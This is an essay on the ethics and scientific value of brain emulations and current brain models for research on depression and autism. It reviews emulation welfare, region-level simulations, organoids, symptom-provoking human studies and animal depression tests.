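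A contented donor's emulation could also become depressed later without anyone intending it. It might miss its body, or find that the donor's family regarded it as a copy. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on a talk by Sandberg, suggests that virtual surroundings might be too boring. Linssen and Koene expect an uploaded person's personality, needs and goals to change, so they suggest testing the emulation immediately, before the changes confuse the comparison with the donor. Metzinger (2013), in *Two Principles for Robot Ethics*, imagines an intelligent machine that suffers because it knows it is a commodity and an interchangeable experimental tool.

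This last possibility is a scientific problem as well as a moral one. An emulation that lost hope on learning that a laboratory owned it might have real depression, but from a cause that no human patient shares, so a drug that helped the emulation might do nothing for human patients.

Faults in the scan or the model could also cause problems. Software that traces neurons sometimes misses synapses, and Linssen and Koene point out that enough missing synapses could erase or distort memories, leaving the emulation with a kind of amnesia. A computer also runs a brain model in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons start to fire in sync when the real ones would not. Excessive synchrony also occurs in epileptic seizures. Linssen and Koene suggest that cheap, low-fidelity emulations might be prone to mental disorders, including new ones. This is a guess, since there are no emulations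 to examine, but it seems reasonable. Deliberate changes could be riskier still. Sloat's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes Carl Shulman, who expected that altering emulations to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes would leave most of them impaired or mentally ill.

Some of these faults would be easy to detect. Researchers could rerun the emulation with time steps half as long, which would take about twice the computation. If the low mood disappeared, it probably came from the simulation. But this test would not reveal a synapse missing from the scan, because it would be missing from every run. Each run might also put someone through the low mood again.

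### Patients nobody may switch off

Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, and that people would have a duty to look after them. If it would be wrong to end the life of a human patient in the same condition, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. In his 2014 article, quoted in MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?*, he warns that this could lead to "a large number of emulation ‘patients’" who need considerable resources, do nothing to advance the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure. Some might have lives not worth living and be unable to say so. Sandberg is unsure whether it would be acceptable to store them while researchers tried to make a better version.

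Michael Cook, who edits MercatorNet, finds the idea of rights for suffering software so absurd that he sees it as a reason to doubt the principle that any being able to suffer deserves protection. However, he gives no reason to think that a damaged emulation could not suffer. Having to look after thousands of such patients would be a good reason not to create them, but it does not show that they would have no claim to care.

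Metzinger gave a harsher warning in *Being No One* (2003), where he compared the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had deliberately engineered to have mental impairments. Ten years later, he expanded on the comparison by asking readers to imagine sitting on an ethics committee that receives a grant application to breed infants with cognitive, emotional and perceptual deficits. The applicants say that studying these children would help to explain the mind and might lead to cures for psychiatric diseases. Any decent committee would refuse, yet Metzinger predicts that the first conscious machines would be in much the same position as these children. Engineering errors would leave them half-deaf, half-blind and clumsy, and they would experience these failings as their own.

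The comparison fits a robot built from scratch better than a copy of an adult. An emulation of a healthy adult would start with the adult's language and memories, so a faulty one would be more like a stroke patient than an infant, and might well be able to complain. A robot's builders also don't intend its deficits, whereas researchers studying depression would want the impairment, as Metzinger's applicants do, and would offer the same justification.

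His principle could allow that justification, because it prohibits creating or risking artificial suffering "unless we have good reasons to do so", and a treatment for depression sounds like a good reason. His later paper *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) is stricter and calls for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that knowingly risks creating artificial consciousness.

The comparison with infants also conflates impairment with suffering, although Metzinger's own account of suffering distinguishes them. On that account, a being suffers when something frustrates its preferences and it is conscious of the frustration. Someone can therefore lack an ability that most people have and not suffer from the lack, because they don't mind it.

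### Why autism is a different case

Nearly everyone who has had a depressive episode is glad when it ends. Autism does not come and go, and it is not itself a form of suffering, although autistic people can suffer a lot from noise, bullying or depression. Over a third of autistic adults have had depression at some point.

The possible sources of illness in an emulation therefore apply differently to the two conditions:

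| Source | Depression | Autism |
|---|---|---|
| The donor's brain | The emulation may start with a current episode, or only with a raised risk | An autistic adult's emulation should be autistic |
| Life as an emulation | Could bring on an episode | Could distress an autistic emulation, but could not make a non-autistic one autistic |
| Faults in the scan or model | Could cause low mood, or behaviour that looks like it | Could cause behaviour that looks like autism, without the early development that defines it |

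Krzanowski and Krzanowski's argument works reasonably well for depression but badly for autism. Most adults could become depressed under enough strain, so their emulations presumably could too. No adult is prone to becoming autistic, and a faithful copy would not be either.

An adult scan would also leave out much of what scientists want to know about autism. Twin studies suggest that genes account for most of the variation in who is autistic, and many of the relevant genes are active before birth, while the cortex is forming. By adulthood the brain has had decades to adapt, and researchers cannot separate the original differences from the adaptations using a single scan. An emulation of an autistic woman might help explain why she finds the sound of a vacuum cleaner unbearable, but not how her brain came to respond that way. To see that happen, researchers would have to emulate a fetus or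 an infant and let it grow up in software, which is very close to the proposal Metzinger hoped every ethics committee would reject.

Many autistic people would object to the aim of such research as well as the method. Supporters of neurodiversity see differences between brains as normal human variation, and think much of the disability in autism comes from surroundings designed for other people. The autistic activist Jim Sinclair told parents in the essay *Don't Mourn for Us* (1993) that there was no normal child hidden behind the autism. If that is right, removing the autism would amount to replacing the person.

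Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in 2012 that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, both sides are failing to understand. Catherine Crompton and colleagues later tested a version of this idea by having people retell a story along chains of eight. All-autistic chains preserved about as much detail as all-non-autistic ones, while mixed chains lost more. The study was small, but it suggests that researchers who studied one autistic emulation alone could blame its social abilities for difficulties that arise between autistic and non-autistic people.

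Everyone in that experiment could listen to a story and retell it, which many autistic people cannot do. In 2021 a commission set up by *The Lancet* proposed the term "profound autism" for those who need an adult carer nearby at all times and who have either very little language or an IQ below 50. A later American study estimated that about 27% of autistic eight-year-olds met a similar definition. Parents and clinicians who favour the term complain that discussing autism as an identity leaves out people who cannot join the discussion. Some of these people injure themselves, have frequent seizures, or cannot tell anyone where they feel pain, and their families want research into causes and treatments. Some autistic advocates dislike the label because they fear it will lead others to give up on the people it describes.

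The families' strongest examples are of seizures, injuries and pain. Treating any of these, or treating depression in an autistic person, would relieve suffering without requiring anyone to regard autism as a defect. Making an autistic emulation less autistic is a different aim and would need a separate justification. Anyone proposing to "treat autism" in an emulation should specify which aim they mean.

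### Greely's dilemma

Piotrowska observes in *Human Brain Surrogates* that mental illness can cause terrible suffering, yet invasive experiments on people's brains are out of the question. Researchers therefore want substitutes for living human brains. Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, calls the existing substitutes brain surrogates and describes four types: gene-edited animals, animals with some human brain cells, lab-grown brain tissue, and living tissue from human brains. A surrogate has to resemble a living human brain closely to be worth studying, but if scientists make it "too good", it may deserve some of the protections that kept them from experimenting on people.

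Greely's four surrogates are all living tissue, so applying his dilemma to emulations extends it. Emulations also make the dilemma sharper. Greely worries that brain tissue in a dish has no body to show distress with. *The Ethics of "Human Brain Surrogates"*, by Neuroskeptic, quotes him as writing, "In a vat, no one can hear you scream." An emulation with a virtual body could say that it was miserable, which would be much better evidence of harm than researchers could get from a dish of cells.

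Some studies might avoid the dilemma. For example, modelling more accurately how an autistic donor processes sound need not make the emulation more distressed, as long as nobody plays it unbearable noises. The experiment need not hurt the emulation, though it would still be a human subject if it were a person.

Depression is harder to study without causing suffering. Metzinger lists conditions that he thinks are necessary for suffering, and argues that blocking any one of them would prevent it. One is having a conscious model of oneself, so that the suffering feels like one's own. An emulation without such a model could hardly feel worthless or guilty, so removing the model would also remove a symptom of depression. Researchers could perhaps still study slowed movement or disturbed sleep in such an emulation, but they could not test whether a drug relieves despair, because the emulation would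 have to be in despair when the trial began.

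## What present brain models of depression and autism can show

Researchers already build computer models of depression and autism, though these are far simpler than emulations. Many of the methods come from the Human Brain Project, a European programme. Daniel Lim thought the project's planned simulations might include persons.

The founders of the Human Brain Project listed new treatments for brain disease among its goals in 2012, according to the project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* quotes Henry Markram's complaint that drugs for mental disorders were "largely empirical", meaning that doctors knew they helped without really knowing why. He thought simulation could do better and said the project could reconstruct the human brain cell by cell within a decade.

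The Human Brain Project had not simulated a whole human brain as it was ending in 2023, Scientific American reported in *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Yves Frégnac, one of about 500 scientists involved, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." The project had received €607 million by then.

The European Commission's own panel of experts gave a more favourable assessment. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) praise the project's brain atlas, its simulation software and above all its work on epilepsy, but they also found that few people used its platform for sharing hospital data. Their main example from psychiatry is a study that used the new atlas to compare brain scans of 73 depressed patients and 73 healthy people. One part of the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, differed most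 between the groups. The study shows more precisely where depressed brains differ, but it did not simulate depression and has not yet led to a treatment.

### How to model one patient's brain

The project's most useful product for medicine was probably The Virtual Brain, free software that simulates a brain region by region instead of cell by cell. Wang, Triebkorn and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual brain twins*, describe how to fit such a model to one person:

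1. Scan the patient with MRI and divide the brain into regions. Their epilepsy model has 162.
2. Use a second kind of MRI, which follows water moving along nerve fibres, to estimate how strongly each pair of regions is connected.
3. Give each region an equation for the average activity of its neurons.
4. Adjust the unknown settings until the simulated activity resembles recordings from the patient.
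5. Add a treatment to the equations, such as an electric current or the removal of a region, and run the model again.

In its simpler form, the equation for region *i* looks roughly like this:

dψᵢ/dt = L(ψᵢ) + Σⱼ ηᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ S(ψⱼ(t − τᵢⱼ)) + u + noise

ψᵢ is the region's activity, and L describes how that activity would change if the region were on its own. The sum adds the signals from every other region *j*. Gᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection, taken from the scan, and τᵢⱼ is the time the signal takes to arrive. S converts a region's activity into the signal it sends. The factor ηᵢⱼ strengthens or weakens a connection, for example to represent a shortage of dopamine, and u is the treatment.

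The fourth step is the hardest. *Virtual Brain Inference (VBI), a flexible and integrative toolkit* describes one method, which runs many simulations with random settings and learns which settings tend to produce which recordings. Given a new patient's recordings, it returns a range of plausible settings with a probability for each. Several settings are usually plausible because many different arrangements of cells and synapses can produce the same activity in a whole region. D'Angelo, Gandini Wheeler-Kingshott and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual brain models*, therefore think fitting can recover the average properties of a circuit but not what its individual cells are doing.

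Epilepsy has provided the best test so far. Wang and colleagues fitted models to 53 patients whose seizures did not respond to drugs. Doctors had also identified about 60% of the regions that the models identified as sources of seizures. Surgeons had operated on 25 of the patients. Among those whose seizures stopped, about 3% of the regions that the models identified lay outside the tissue that the surgeons had removed. Among those whose seizures continued, about 41% did, as one would expect if the models had found sources that the surgeons left behind. These comparisons used past cases, so a trial with 356 patients is now testing whether the models improve surgery.

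Modelling of psychiatric disorders is much further behind. D'Angelo and colleagues review what these models have shown in patients with dementia, Parkinson's disease, ataxia, multiple sclerosis and epilepsy, but report no similar results for depression or autism. A seizure has a location and is obvious in a recording of brain activity. Most psychiatric disorders have no such marker, and Wang and colleagues note that scientists still disagree about their causes, so modellers don't know which setting to change.

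The European Union is funding Virtual Brain Twin, a project that aims to let psychiatrists try drugs and brain stimulation on a model of a patient before using them on the patient. It began in January 2024 with a €10 million grant, according to EBRAINS, the research platform that grew out of the Human Brain Project. The project is starting with schizophrenia, for which existing drugs give 30–50% of patients too little help. Its first official report, CORDIS's *Virtual Brain Twin for personalised treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*, covers the 18 months to June 2025. By then the 17 partners had built a whole-brain model that includes the dopamine system, but they were still preparing clinical trials.

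### Weakening inhibition to imitate depression

A brief magnetic pulse to the head makes the brain respond electrically, and the response tends to be larger in people with depression. This is puzzling because depressed people seem to have less GABA, the brain's main inhibitory neurotransmitter, yet in healthy people a larger response goes with more GABA. Hofsähs, Pille and colleagues (2026), in *The Virtual Brain links transcranial magnetic stimulation evoked potentials*, used The Virtual Brain to look for a way weaker inhibition could produce a larger response.

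Researchers started with recordings from 20 healthy young adults who had received pulses over the part of the brain that controls the right hand. Their model had 200 regions, each with three populations of neurons: one of the cortex's main output cells, one of excitatory cells and one of inhibitory cells. They adjusted the connections until the simulated response resembled each volunteer's, and did this 100 times per person. The simulated and real responses matched fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.63.

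In some runs they then changed the number of inhibitory synapses, and in others how quickly inhibitory signals die away, by up to 50% in either direction. Covering every combination of volunteer, fit and setting took 202,000 simulations.

Removing inhibitory synapses made the response grow, slowly at first and then steeply, while adding them made little difference. So in this model, a shortage of inhibition can produce the larger response seen in patients. Hofsähs and colleagues suggest that specific faults in GABA signalling may be the cause and could be targets for treatment.

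The other setting, how quickly inhibitory signals fade, complicates this because the response grew on average both when they faded more slowly and when they faded faster. A doctor who measured a large response in a patient could not work backwards to a single fault. The study also used no data from depressed people, so its very high correlations (0.99) measure how well smooth curves fit the model's own averages, not how well the model fits patients.

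*Mitigating activity mixing with personalized whole-brain modeling* comes closer to the illness by fitting models to magnetic recordings from patients with depression, using each patient's own brain connections. The models aim to reproduce how brain regions synchronise. Neither study models the illness as a patient would describe it. Turning down inhibition in Hofsähs and colleagues' model makes a simulated electrical signal larger but does not produce sadness. The model has six equations per region, or 1,200 in all, and none represents guilt, tiredness or loss of interest.

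### Excitation and inhibition in autism

Most computational work on autism concerns the balance between excitation, which makes neurons more likely to fire, and inhibition, which makes them less likely to. Autistic people have epilepsy unusually often, which led to the theory that their brains have too much excitation relative to inhibition.

Nobody can count all the excitatory and inhibitory signals in a living person's brain, but a model can suggest an indirect way to estimate their balance. *Qualitative EEG abnormalities in ASD reflect inhibition-dominated brain dynamics* (Avramiea, Juarez-Martinez and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that the same group derived from a simulated network. It relates the strength of a brain rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles per second to how its fluctuations persist over time. In the simulated network, the two rise and fall together when inhibition dominates, and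 move in opposite directions when excitation does. The same calculation on a person's EEG, a recording from electrodes on the scalp, estimates the balance in that person's brain. As a check, the group gave healthy volunteers zolpidem, a sleeping pill that strengthens GABA's effects, and the estimated ratio of excitation to inhibition fell, as expected.

Avramiea and colleagues applied the measure to 222 autistic people and 162 others, using just under two minutes of usable EEG from each. An earlier study of 100 autistic children had found unusually high ratios in some and unusually low ones in others. In the newer work, visible abnormalities in autistic people's EEGs were associated with activity dominated by inhibition, the reverse of what the original theory predicts. One possible explanation is that some brains increase inhibition to compensate for a tendency towards seizures.

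Other researchers still start from the original theory. *A novel image-based neuronal network model framework for understanding visual multistability* studies what happens when each eye sees a different picture. People see one picture for a while, then the other, and those with more severe autism generally take longer to switch. The researchers simulate this switching and raise the ratio of excitation to inhibition in two separate ways, by strengthening excitation or by weakening inhibition, because experiments disagree about which of them differs in autism.

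Brain scans suggest that both chemical systems are involved. *Local activity alterations in individuals with autism correlate with neurotransmitter properties* compares autistic and non-autistic people in two samples, each with about 400 autistic people and a similar number of non-autistic people. In both samples, autistic people had lower activity in certain regions, in a pattern resembling the changes that ketamine causes. Ketamine blocks a receptor for glutamate, the main excitatory neurotransmitter. But similar patterns can have different causes, so the resemblance does not show that autism and ketamine affect the brain in the same way.

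The direction of the imbalance matters for treatment. Bumetanide, a drug that some researchers hoped would strengthen inhibition, did no better than a placebo in two large trials with autistic children, which the sponsors stopped in 2021. If some of the children already had too much inhibition, a drug that added more is unlikely to have helped them. Avramiea and colleagues hope their measure could help doctors choose a drug for each patient. But their study excluded autistic people with an IQ below about 50, so it is of little use for many people with profound autism.

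### A mouse cortex and human tissue in a dish

The mouse-cortex simulation on the Fugaku supercomputer models each neuron separately. Its builders at the Allen Institute and the University of Electro-Communications want to use it to study how seizures spread and how Alzheimer's disease damages circuits before symptoms appear. They have not claimed that it can model depression or autism.

Simulation speed is one limit on what present brain models can show about depression and autism. The supercomputer Fugaku needs about 32 seconds to simulate one second of the mouse cortex, so simulating even a two-week depressive episode at that speed would take about 448 days. Pipa and colleagues also say that learning and development take too long for present computers to simulate at the level of cells, and autism develops over years.

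Scientists can study human brain development without a supercomputer by growing organoids, which are tiny three-dimensional pieces of living tissue made from stem cells. They can make the stem cells from a patient's skin or blood. In 2015 Jessica Mariani, Flora Vaccarino and colleagues at Yale grew brain organoids from members of four families in which someone had both autism and a large head. The autistic people's organoids made too many inhibitory neurons, and reducing the activity of one gene, FOXG1, corrected this. In 2023 the same laboratory compared organoids from 13 autistic boys with organoids from their fathers. This time the clearest difference was in excitatory neurons. Organoids from boys with large heads had more of one kind of excitatory neuron than their fathers' organoids, while those from the other boys had fewer.

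Both studies were small, but they suggest how the brains of different autistic people may begin to diverge before birth. Their results also fit the EEG evidence that autism has no single imbalance. But an organoid has no childhood or social life, so it cannot show whether or how an early surplus of neurons leads to a dislike of eye contact.

Ethicists worry much more about brain organoids than about other kinds. De Jongh, Massey and colleagues (2022), in *Organoids*, reviewed 62 articles on organoid ethics and found that 49 discussed brain organoids, which raise questions about consciousness and moral status that a miniature gut does not. They also describe interviews in which some people feared that a brain organoid would reveal its donor's emotions. This fear seems mistaken, since an organoid grown from skin cells inherits the donor's genes but none of their memories or moods.

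The International Society for Stem Cell Research said in 2021 that there was no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in organoids, but that researchers should watch for signs of either as the tissue becomes more complex. Cleber Trujillo and colleagues had already grown organoids whose electrical rhythms resembled some features of premature babies' EEGs. This is weak evidence of consciousness, because simple networks can also produce rhythms. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests taking the possibility of sentience seriously if an organoid has a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. Present organoids lack nearly all of these features, and most are too small and have too few blood vessels to develop them.

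### Could a region-level model be a subject?

A model such as the one by Hofsähs and colleagues gives even less reason for concern. Chalmers's argument for conscious software applies to a copy with the same organisation as a brain, down to the way each neuron responds. A region-level model lacks that organisation because it replaces hundreds of millions of neurons with a few averages.

D'Angelo and colleagues, who build such models, conclude that the models lack essential mechanisms that scientists associate with intelligence and consciousness. They note that each region usually consists of just two elements, one excitatory and one inhibitory, and that every region uses the same equations even though real circuits differ enormously. The models also have no senses or body, and they cannot learn, so nothing that happens to them has a lasting effect.

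Another gap is that many brain models reproduce activity without representing the world, as Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness*. When a person feels worthless, some of their brain activity represents a harsh judgement of themselves. The depression model contains neither that judgement nor a self.

None of this proves that the model feels nothing, since a few philosophers think that even very simple systems have some experience. But on their view a thermostat might too, so running a depression model would raise no special problem.

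D'Angelo and colleagues expect most of the gaps to narrow over the next five to ten years. Some modellers are replacing the averages with neurons that fire separately, and others are adding neuromodulators. Neither change alone should cause much alarm. For example, a simulated serotonin system might change the rhythm of the whole model without making it capable of unhappiness.

A model that had a body and could learn would be more worrying. Researchers have connected simulated parts of the brain to robots that learn from their mistakes, and D'Angelo and colleagues expect the same to happen with whole-brain models. A model that could sense damage to its body, learn to avoid it and give up other goals to do so would show some of the signs that scientists use to judge whether animals feel pain. If it also kept a lasting record of itself and its past, the case for caution would be much stronger.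 The reassurance that integrated information theory gives about ordinary computers would not apply to brain-like chips, which D'Angelo and colleagues think may be necessary for speed.

Size is a poor guide to how much concern a simulation deserves. Farisco and colleagues describe a ranking of five types of simulation by biological realism, in which huge networks built only to test computers come last. Such a network with a billion neurons might deserve less concern than a faithful copy of a mouse brain.

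### What a full emulation could add

The best scientific argument for emulating patients is that researchers could see what would have happened without the treatment. When a depressed person recovers after eight weeks on a drug, nobody can tell whether they would have recovered anyway, because many episodes end without treatment. Clinical trials compare groups, so they show what helps on average but not what helped a particular patient. Restarting an emulation from a saved copy would let researchers compare the same patient with and without the drug, although they would have to repeat the runs many times to separate the drug's effect from random variation in brain activity.

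An emulation would also let researchers connect cells to symptoms. Most antidepressants begin to change serotonin signalling within hours but take weeks to lift a patient's mood, and nobody is sure why. A region-level model doesn't include individual synapses, so researchers can't look there for the answer. In a good emulation, they could record every synapse throughout those weeks, reverse one set of changes at a time, and ask the emulation how it felt. They could also follow a sound through an autistic donor's emulated brain to find where it becomes unbearable, then check whether changing one group of synapses made it tolerable.

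These advantages depend on the emulation being accurate, which makes the argument partly circular. To copy a brain's response to an antidepressant, modellers would first have to measure how real neurons respond to it over several weeks, and they might learn what they wanted to know from those measurements alone. The argument is stronger for effects that arise only when billions of well-understood parts interact.

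Simpler models may also be enough. Wang and colleagues want a patient's model to be as simple as the clinical question allows, and the epilepsy results suggest that a model with 162 regions can be useful to a surgeon. Organoids may also lead to treatments without a model of an entire person. In 2024 Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford reported a candidate drug for Timothy syndrome, a rare genetic condition that often involves autism and epilepsy. The drug corrected the underlying fault in neurons grown from patients' cells, including neurons in organoids that the team had transplanted into rats.

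Success with seizures and single genes may not carry over to despair, which can't be seen in a recording or reported by an organoid. Pipa and colleagues mention a 2023 study of people with severe depression who had electrodes implanted as a treatment, in which researchers found a brain signal that could help doctors adjust the stimulation. Those patients could say how they felt, and could agree or refuse to take part. An emulation would still be needed only to restart the same episode from the same moment or to see every synapse while it ran. A laboratory that proposed to emulate a depressed patient should have to explain why its question required one of these.

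## What experiments that induce symptoms in people and animals teach

Studies in which psychiatric researchers deliberately provoke symptoms in living people are the nearest precedent for an experiment on a depressed emulation. *Psychiatric Symptom Provoking Studies*, Rosenstein's 1998 testimony to the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, describes how researchers give someone a psychological, physical or chemical challenge that produces psychiatric symptoms, in order to learn what causes those symptoms in the brain. For instance, breathing carbon dioxide or receiving an infusion of lactate can set off a panic attack. Researchers intend these symptoms, unlike any worsening that a patient may suffer by accident in an ordinary drug trial.

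### A drink that lowers serotonin

The brain makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid that people get only from food. To lower serotonin, researchers give a volunteer a drink of many other amino acids but no tryptophan. *The effects of tryptophan depletion on mood and psychiatric symptoms* (Van der Does, 2001) describes two ways this works. The body starts building proteins from the drink, which uses up the tryptophan in the blood. The other amino acids also compete with the remaining tryptophan for transport into the brain. Tryptophan in the blood reaches its lowest level after five to seven hours and recovers once the volunteer eats normally.

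Fifteen women took part in one of the best-known studies, *Relapse of depression after rapid depletion of tryptophan* (1997). All had recovered from repeated episodes of major depression and stopped medication. Each woman drank the tryptophan-free mixture and a balanced mixture on separate occasions, and neither she nor the people rating her mood knew which was which. The tryptophan-free drink cut the women's blood tryptophan by 75%. Within seven hours, ten of the 15 had temporary but clinically significant symptoms of depression. Van der Does counts five of these as full recurrences and five as partial. On the Hamilton scale, a clinician's rating of depression, scores rose by an average of 7.3 points after the tryptophan-free drink and 0.15 after the balanced one.

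In an earlier study, Pedro Delgado and colleagues (1990) gave the drink to 21 patients who had improved on antidepressants. Eleven relapsed by the end of the day and three more by the next morning. These patients often had the same gloomy thoughts as before treatment, and they recovered over a day or two after returning to ordinary food.

In these studies, "relapse" means a high score on a rating scale. ACNP (2000), a publication of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, defines it as a rise of more than 50% in the Hamilton score, to at least 18, a definition adapted from Delgado's group. A diagnosis of depression, however, requires two weeks of symptoms, and some symptoms, such as weight loss, cannot develop within hours. Van der Does also thinks most patients' scores did not rise enough to suggest a full clinical relapse. The studies therefore reproduce part of a depressive episode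 for a short time, which makes them easier to justify but limits what they can show about the illness.

Psychiatrists still disagree about what the results mean. The drink has little effect on the mood of healthy people with no obvious risk factors, so *Fifty years on*, a 2023 review, rejects the idea that low serotonin is enough to cause depression. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a sceptical 2022 review, questions whether the drink reliably lowers serotonin in the brain and suggests that other effects, such as changes in the brain's blood vessels, could explain the results. *A leaky umbrella has little value* replies that the sceptics left out the strongest evidence. In eight samples of people with a history of depression who were not taking antidepressants, the drink lowered mood by 1.9 standard deviations, a very large effect. Removing one outlying sample reduced this to 1.06, and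 several of the samples came from the same research group. A study of 14 other recovered patients, also off medication, found no effect on mood.

The commissioner David Cox told Rosenstein that someone who hits an engine with a hammer learns that the engine stops, but not how it worked. This seems a fair worry about tryptophan depletion. An emulation might help if it modeled serotonin and other relevant chemicals accurately, because researchers could then check directly whether serotonin had fallen and what else had changed.

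Researchers can adjust how strongly they provoke symptoms. *A Comprehensive Review of Nutritional Influences on the Serotonergic System* describes a study of 20 recovered patients in which 100 grams of the mixture caused a temporary relapse and 50 grams mostly did not. A weaker dose therefore spares the volunteers but may not produce the symptoms researchers want to study.

Predicting who will react badly is harder. *Predictors of Mood Response to Acute Tryptophan Depletion* (Booij, Van der Does and colleagues, 2002) pooled data on individual patients from six studies. A history of serious suicidal thoughts was one predictor of a fall in mood, so some of the people who react most clearly are also those a careful researcher would be most reluctant to include. *Using acute tryptophan depletion to investigate predictors of treatment response in adolescents* (Stewart, Hood and colleagues, 2018)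 later set out a plan to extend the method to teenagers with major depression.

Christopher McDougle and colleagues tried the same drink on autistic adults in 1996. Of the 17 who completed the study, 11 got clearly worse. They paced, rocked, flapped their hands and hit themselves more. Many autistic people find rocking and flapping calming, so these movements need not be signs of suffering, but the participants were also more anxious and less happy. A researcher who counted only "autistic behaviour" would have lumped harmless movements together with self-injury. The same mistake would be easy to make with an autistic emulation.

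### Ketamine and psychosis

Ketamine can relieve depression, but it can also cause psychotic symptoms. In 1994 John Krystal and colleagues at Yale gave low doses to healthy volunteers and observed distorted perception, disorganised thinking and emotional withdrawal that resembled symptoms of schizophrenia. The results supported the theory that the glutamate system plays a part in schizophrenia.

In 1995, Adrienne Lahti and colleagues gave ketamine to people who already had schizophrenia. Ketamine worsened their hallucinations and delusions, usually for less than half an hour, and the symptoms closely resembled those from their own past episodes. But in several patients, effects came on late or lasted for 8 to 24 hours. Six patients also took ketamine after at least four weeks without antipsychotic medication, to test whether the medication blocked the effect, and it apparently did not.

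### Miller and Rosenstein's conditions

Rosenstein told the commission that the bioethicist Frank Miller had prompted him to think harder about such studies. Miller sat on the same ethics review board, and was troubled by the idea of doctors taking someone who was sick and making them feel worse. The two men concluded in a joint paper that these studies can be ethical if they are done well. Their main conditions come to this:

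1. The science is sound and likely to produce valuable information.
2. Researchers do not take stable patients off medication solely to provoke symptoms, and they keep any drug-free period as short as possible.
3. They exclude people with a strong history of suicidal behaviour or violence from high-risk studies, unless there are compelling reasons and extra protections.
4. Participants are able to decide for themselves. They understand that the researchers expect symptoms and that the purpose of the study is not to help them.
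5. The challenge is strong enough to produce a measurable effect, but no stronger.
6. Researchers monitor participants closely and follow them up, with a higher standard of care than ordinary treatment.

Timing also matters. Rosenstein thought that asking someone in an acute episode to feel worse for a while was much more serious than asking a person in remission. The condition about medication would make Lahti's drug-free test hard to justify unless the patients were stopping their medication for another reason.

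Rosenstein compared symptom-provoking studies with cardiac stress tests, in which doctors make a patient exercise to see whether the heart copes. Eric Cassell, a physician on the commission, rejected the comparison because a stress test leads to an effective treatment. He also complained that Rosenstein kept describing the symptoms as short and mild when he could say only that they probably would be, and said that ethical rules are for "when things go badly".

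Rosenstein knew of no catastrophic reactions to the challenges themselves, but Alexander Capron, another commissioner, pointed out that a lack of reported harm means little if nobody has looked for it. Rosenstein could name just one long-term follow-up, which found no later panic attacks in healthy volunteers a year after they had inhaled carbon dioxide. He did not think researchers routinely followed up their participants. The lack of follow-up was probably the weakest part of his case, because some psychiatrists suspect that each episode of depression makes the next one more likely.

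### Is it wrong to cause symptoms at all?

Some critics thought no conditions would be enough. Vera Hassner Sharav, a campaigner for research subjects, argued in 1999 that doctors who induce psychosis in patients for science violate their duty to do no harm. R. Alta Charo, a law professor on the commission, was more moderate. She saw symptom-provoking studies as on the same spectrum as other research, but thought it unusual for doctors to harm people deliberately rather than just risk harming them.

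A ban on all deliberate harm would also rule out studies that most people accept. Researchers infect healthy volunteers with malaria to test vaccines, then cure them. If that is permissible, a psychiatric study cannot be wrong merely because researchers intend to make somebody ill. A better objection is that psychiatric symptoms can make people less able to protect themselves. Someone with malaria can still ask to leave the trial. Someone delusional may not understand that they are in one, and someone hopeless may see no point in asking to leave.

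The commission published its report, *Research Involving Persons with Mental Disorders That May Affect Decisionmaking Capacity*, in December 1998. It told ethics review boards to examine symptom-provoking studies with extra care, but did not call for a ban. It said boards should reject research on people with mental disorders if researchers could do it with other subjects. For any study with more than minimal risk, an independent professional should normally assess whether each person is capable of consenting. The commission also said researchers must respect any participant's objection, even if that person lacks the capacity to consent.

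The strictest proposed rules covered riskier studies that offered participants no medical benefit. Most symptom-provoking studies offer none. Someone unable to consent could take part only if they had authorised that kind of research while still capable, or if a new national panel had approved the study. The federal government never turned these proposals into binding regulations, but NIMH set up an additional group to examine grant applications for studies that involved provoking symptoms or stopping medication. Yanos, Stanley and Greene (2009), in *Research Risk for Persons With Psychiatric Disorders*, still found no consensus on how to judge the risks of psychiatric research.

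### Swimming mice and sugar water

Animal experiments can be much harsher, because they don't require the animal's consent. In the forced swim test, a researcher puts a mouse in a cylinder of water with no way out, usually for six minutes. The mouse first swims and tries to climb the sides, then floats, moving only enough to keep its head above water. The researcher measures how long it floats, usually during the last four minutes. Roger Porsolt and colleagues introduced the test in 1977 and interpreted floating as a kind of despair. Antidepressants tended to keep the animals swimming longer.

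Other scientists think that floating is simply a good way to save energy after learning that escape is impossible. The drugs can also change a mouse's behaviour after one to three doses, whereas patients usually need weeks of treatment. The test is fairly good at detecting drugs that resemble existing antidepressants, but that does not mean it detects relief from depression.

Emily Trunnell, a scientist at the animal rights group PETA, and Constança Carvalho examined large drug companies' use of the forced swim test and reported in 2021 that none of the experimental compounds they found had become an approved treatment for depression. This doesn't prove that the test is worse than the alternatives, because PETA campaigns against it and most experimental psychiatric drugs fail whichever animal tests they pass. But it does make it hard to argue that the test has been useful enough to justify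 putting animals through it.

Paul Willner and colleagues developed a slower procedure, chronic mild stress, in the 1980s. For several weeks, researchers expose rats to a changing series of annoyances, such as damp bedding, a tilted cage, an unfamiliar cage mate or a night with the lights on. They then offer each rat plain water and weakly sweetened water. Unstressed rats prefer the sweetened water. Stressed rats often lose some of that preference, which researchers interpret as a loss of pleasure. Antidepressants restore it over several weeks, much as they do a patient's mood.

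This procedure imitates depression better, but it does not work reliably in every laboratory. Most researchers who answered a survey by Willner said it worked well in theirs, but a sizeable minority said it worked only partly or not at all. A drug that works in stressed rodents may also fail in people. Drugs that block a receptor for CRF, a hormone that starts the body's stress response, looked promising in several rodent models but did no better than a placebo in patients with depression.

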